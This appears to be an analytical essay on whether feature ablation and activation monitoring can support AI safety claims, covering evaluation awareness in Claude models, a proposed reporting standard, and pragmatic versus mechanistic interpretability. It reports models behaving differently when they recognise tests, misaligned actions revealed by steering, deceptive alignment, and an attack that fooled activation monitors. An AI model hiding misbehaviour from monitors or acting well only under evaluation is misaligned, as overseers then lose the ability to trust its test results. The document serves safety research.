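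By the formula p ≈ 3/n, showing that a feature used as a monitor misses fewer than 1% of deceptive answers would require about 300 independent deceptive answers, with the feature active in every one. Those answers would also have to resemble those it will check in deployment. Researchers rarely have so many confirmed cases of natural deception, so they sometimes train models to misbehave in known ways. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Such models supply plenty of confirmed cases, but they may represent tests differently from a model that learned to recognise them by itself.

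In 2024, Bailey and colleagues optimised inputs to get harmful answers from a model while keeping its activations looking harmless to monitors. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. A feature that is active in every ordinary case of a behaviour may therefore be inactive when someone is trying to hide the behaviour.

Anthropic now directly monitors whether its models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from the safety audits, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier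 models.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is a strong one. A reading that "connects" a state to a choice sounds causal, but if the investigator only reads activations, it is evidence of association. The score shows how often the recognition of tests seems to matter. It doesn't show what the model would have done without it, which researchers could estimate by suppressing the recognition on the same transcripts.

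### Will deleting the feature remove the behaviour?

The removal claim is about deployment, where the model will receive untested inputs and may undergo further training. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, suppression had a clear effect on the honeypots, a slight effect on research sabotage and no effect on financial crimes. A developer who had tested only the honeypots would have overestimated its effect elsewhere.

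The effect also depended on how far training had progressed. When Anthropic suppressed the same kinds of direction in the earlier version, the model stopped mentioning tests for almost every direction, and misaligned actions rose by much more than in the final model. The rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. The difference between versions also means that an intervention's effect can change within a single training run, so developers would have to repeat the experiment after each significant update.

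OpenAI's persona feature raises the same issue. If a few hundred harmless examples can restore the model's good behaviour, other examples might bring the misalignment back. Steering against the feature reduces misalignment in the current model, but it doesn't show that retraining on bad examples couldn't produce the same behaviour through different features.

Backups are another obstacle, since later components can make up for an ablated one. Different features may also produce different forms of the behaviour, as Joad and colleagues found for refusal. Deleting a "deception direction" might similarly stop a model from telling outright lies but not from leaving out important facts.

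Anthropic wanted to estimate how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not recognise tests. If the 14 directions miss some of the ways the model represents tests, it may still have recognised them, and the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8–9%. If the steering caused misbehaviour by disrupting the model, the true rate could be lower. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on misbehaviour in ordinary use, but it does show that the 0% rate in the original test was not robust.

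### Does an inactive feature mean the behaviour is absent?

The absence claim is that the behaviour does not occur when the feature is inactive. This is logically equivalent to the claim that the feature is active whenever the behaviour occurs. So a developer who wants to treat an inactive deception feature as proof of honesty has to show that the model *never* deceives while that feature is inactive.

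Suppose that ablating the feature stops every deceptive answer on 500 test prompts. This shows that the model needed the feature to deceive on those prompts, at least when its activation is replaced with the value used in the ablation. The model might still deceive by another route on other prompts, and the size of the effect on the original 500 doesn't make that less likely. Ablation starts from cases in which the feature is active, so it can't establish that the model never deceives when the feature is inactive. A better test would be to collect deceptive answers without using the feature to find them, and check whether the feature was inactive in any of them.

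Theories of constitution differ in how well they could support a safety conclusion. Matched interlevel experiments can't show that a list of constituents is complete, but the no de-coupling theory could in principle support an absence claim. If the behaviour can't change without a change in some member of a set of features, then a run in which every member has the same value as on an honest run must also be honest. This inference requires checking the whole set, so finding one member inactive doesn't show that the behaviour is absent. Establishing that the behaviour can't change independently of the set also takes an open-ended search for counterexamples.

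One of Anthropic's results shows how an absence claim can fail. In the compliance scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test, but suppressing the direction for tests changed its decision. Anthropic regards this as suggestive evidence that the model had recognised the test without saying so. Inferring from its silence that it was unaware would probably have been a mistake.

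Internal readings can fail in the same way. On the scale that cheema describes, a score of 1 means that a state is absent from the readouts, but it may still be present in the model in a form the tools do not detect. The 57% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts that scored below 6 are therefore not all cases in which the model was unaware of being tested, and scores from 2 to 5 explicitly allow for weak evidence that it was aware.

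### How much weight do developers give to this evidence?

A full safety assessment has to include claims of absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of that summer, argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Its four supporting arguments concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the models' specific training, and the results of the alignment assessment. The report also argues that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The conclusion therefore doesn't rest on any one feature being inactive.

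Anthropic also lists the assessment's main limitations. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Either problem would weaken the argument from the alignment assessment. For example, a model that recognises tests might behave well in exactly the situations that supply the evidence.

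The claim that the models lack strong hidden capabilities could be true even if nobody knew which features produce misaligned behaviour. But it would not hold for later models that develop such capabilities, and a safety conclusion about those models would have to rely more on evidence about their internal workings.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's argument without repeating its experiments. They took on the review before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the update describes. Anthropic could veto or redact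 the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The stated reason was therefore how models had behaved, not a new finding about their features.

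### Are prediction and control enough?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, judging methods by whether they help with measurable tasks. Joshi and colleagues contrast this approach with using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. On the pragmatic view, it doesn't matter much whether a feature is a constituent of deception, a cause of it or a background condition, as long as monitoring or suppressing the feature works.

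The Sonnet 4.5 experiments give this view some support. Nobody knew exactly what the 14 directions represented, and Anthropic says it does not yet understand how they affected behaviour. Suppressing them still revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary test had missed, and gave Anthropic a reason to ask for more realistic tests. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, because experience had shown that it relieved pain.

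That kind of success depends on later cases resembling the tested ones. Aspirin works much the same way in the next patient as in the last, but an AI model may behave differently in deployment because it can distinguish deployment from a test, and good test results can't rule this out. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under supervision while having other aims. They warn that larger models may develop reasoning that researchers can't trace, and that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail without warning.

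An explanation of the mechanism could give researchers a reason to expect the same result in new situations. If they knew that every deceptive answer had to pass through one step of a computation, they could reasonably expect a monitor on that step to work on untested prompts. But a wrong explanation would give false confidence, which Barez and colleagues count among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. They also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss.

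Joshi and colleagues propose a position between these two. They ask researchers to specify the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they will use to estimate it, and the set of explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. They call this set an equivalence class. The evidence determines a quantity if that quantity has the same value under every explanation in the class, even when nobody can say which explanation is right.

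Ablating a feature might make a model deceive less when users can't check its answers. The feature could encode an intention to deceive, or only that the user can't check. Either way, ablating it should reduce deception on new prompts of the same kind, so a developer can rely on that prediction without knowing which explanation is right. The difference matters on prompts where users can check. There, a feature that encodes an intention to deceive should be active whenever the model deceives, but one that encodes only the user's inability to check will be inactive whether or not the model deceives. An inactive feature is therefore evidence of honesty on these prompts only if the feature encodes an intention to deceive.

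A developer can therefore often do without a claim about constitution, but can't ignore the mechanism altogether. The surviving explanations need to predict the same behaviour in the situations that matter, and the only way to check this is to identify the serious rival explanations and work out what each predicts.

New kinds of experiment can also distinguish between things that existing tests can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but a magnet can reveal that only one is magnetised. Likewise, a model that behaves well on principle and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test could give identical answers in every ordinary evaluation. Suppressing the models' ability to recognise tests might reveal the difference, if the suppression is complete and does no other damage.

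### A reporting standard

Readers can check a safety claim against the evidence only if the researchers report enough about the experiment. Seven items would cover most of the ways in which ablations mislead:

| Item | What researchers should report | What Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The exact measure, who or what scores it, and the sense of "behaviour" that the conclusion is about | Counted misaligned actions and mentions of tests in set scenarios |
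| Substitute value | The replacement or steering formula, its strength, and where it applies | Subtracted a scaled direction at every token position, with the strength tuned by hand |
| Matched ranges | The feature's values on natural prompts with and without the behaviour, and its value after the intervention | Scaled dictionary elements to the residual stream, not to each feature's natural range |
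| Selectivity | Random interventions of the same size, and results on closely related tasks | Used ten random elements and excluded garbled responses |
| Joint ablations | The effect of removing the feature together with possible backups, compared with random sets of the same size | Compared the effects of individual directions |
| Held-out inputs | Results on prompts that played no part in choosing the feature or the strength | Tried several test sets and an earlier version of the model |
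| Rival explanations | The main alternatives, what each predicts, and which ones the experiment excludes | Discussed combined features and impaired reasoning but could not exclude them |

Researchers usually take too little care with held-out inputs. If they try 14 directions at several strengths and report the largest effect, they will tend to overestimate it, because the largest of many results is usually partly luck. They can avoid this by choosing the direction and strength on one set of prompts and measuring the effect once on another. The second set should also differ in kind from the first, since new honeypots written from the same template test little more than the old ones.

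For a deception feature, the selectivity tests could include writing a convincing villain, keeping a confidence for good reason, and explaining another person's false belief. If ablation harms all three, the feature probably encodes something broader than deception.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A controlled effect is enough to show that a feature is relevant to a behaviour, without joint ablations. A claim that ablating the feature removes the behaviour requires joint ablations and repeated tests after further training. To support a claim that monitoring the feature can detect the behaviour, researchers need to report how many confirmed cases of the behaviour occurred while the feature was inactive, which ablations don't measure, and how they found those cases.

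In an imaginary example, researchers replace a deception feature's activation with its value on matched honest prompts, and the rate of deceptive answers falls from 40% to 12% on 500 new prompts of three kinds. Random changes of the same size lower it only to 38%. The model still explains other people's false beliefs as well as before. Also removing two suspected backup features lowers the rate to 5%, compared with 11% when the researchers remove two random features instead. The feature is inactive in 21 of 300 deceptive answers that the researchers found by other means. The developer could fairly say that the feature affects deception on prompts like these, but because of the 21 misses, it could not treat the feature's inactivity as proof that the model is honest.
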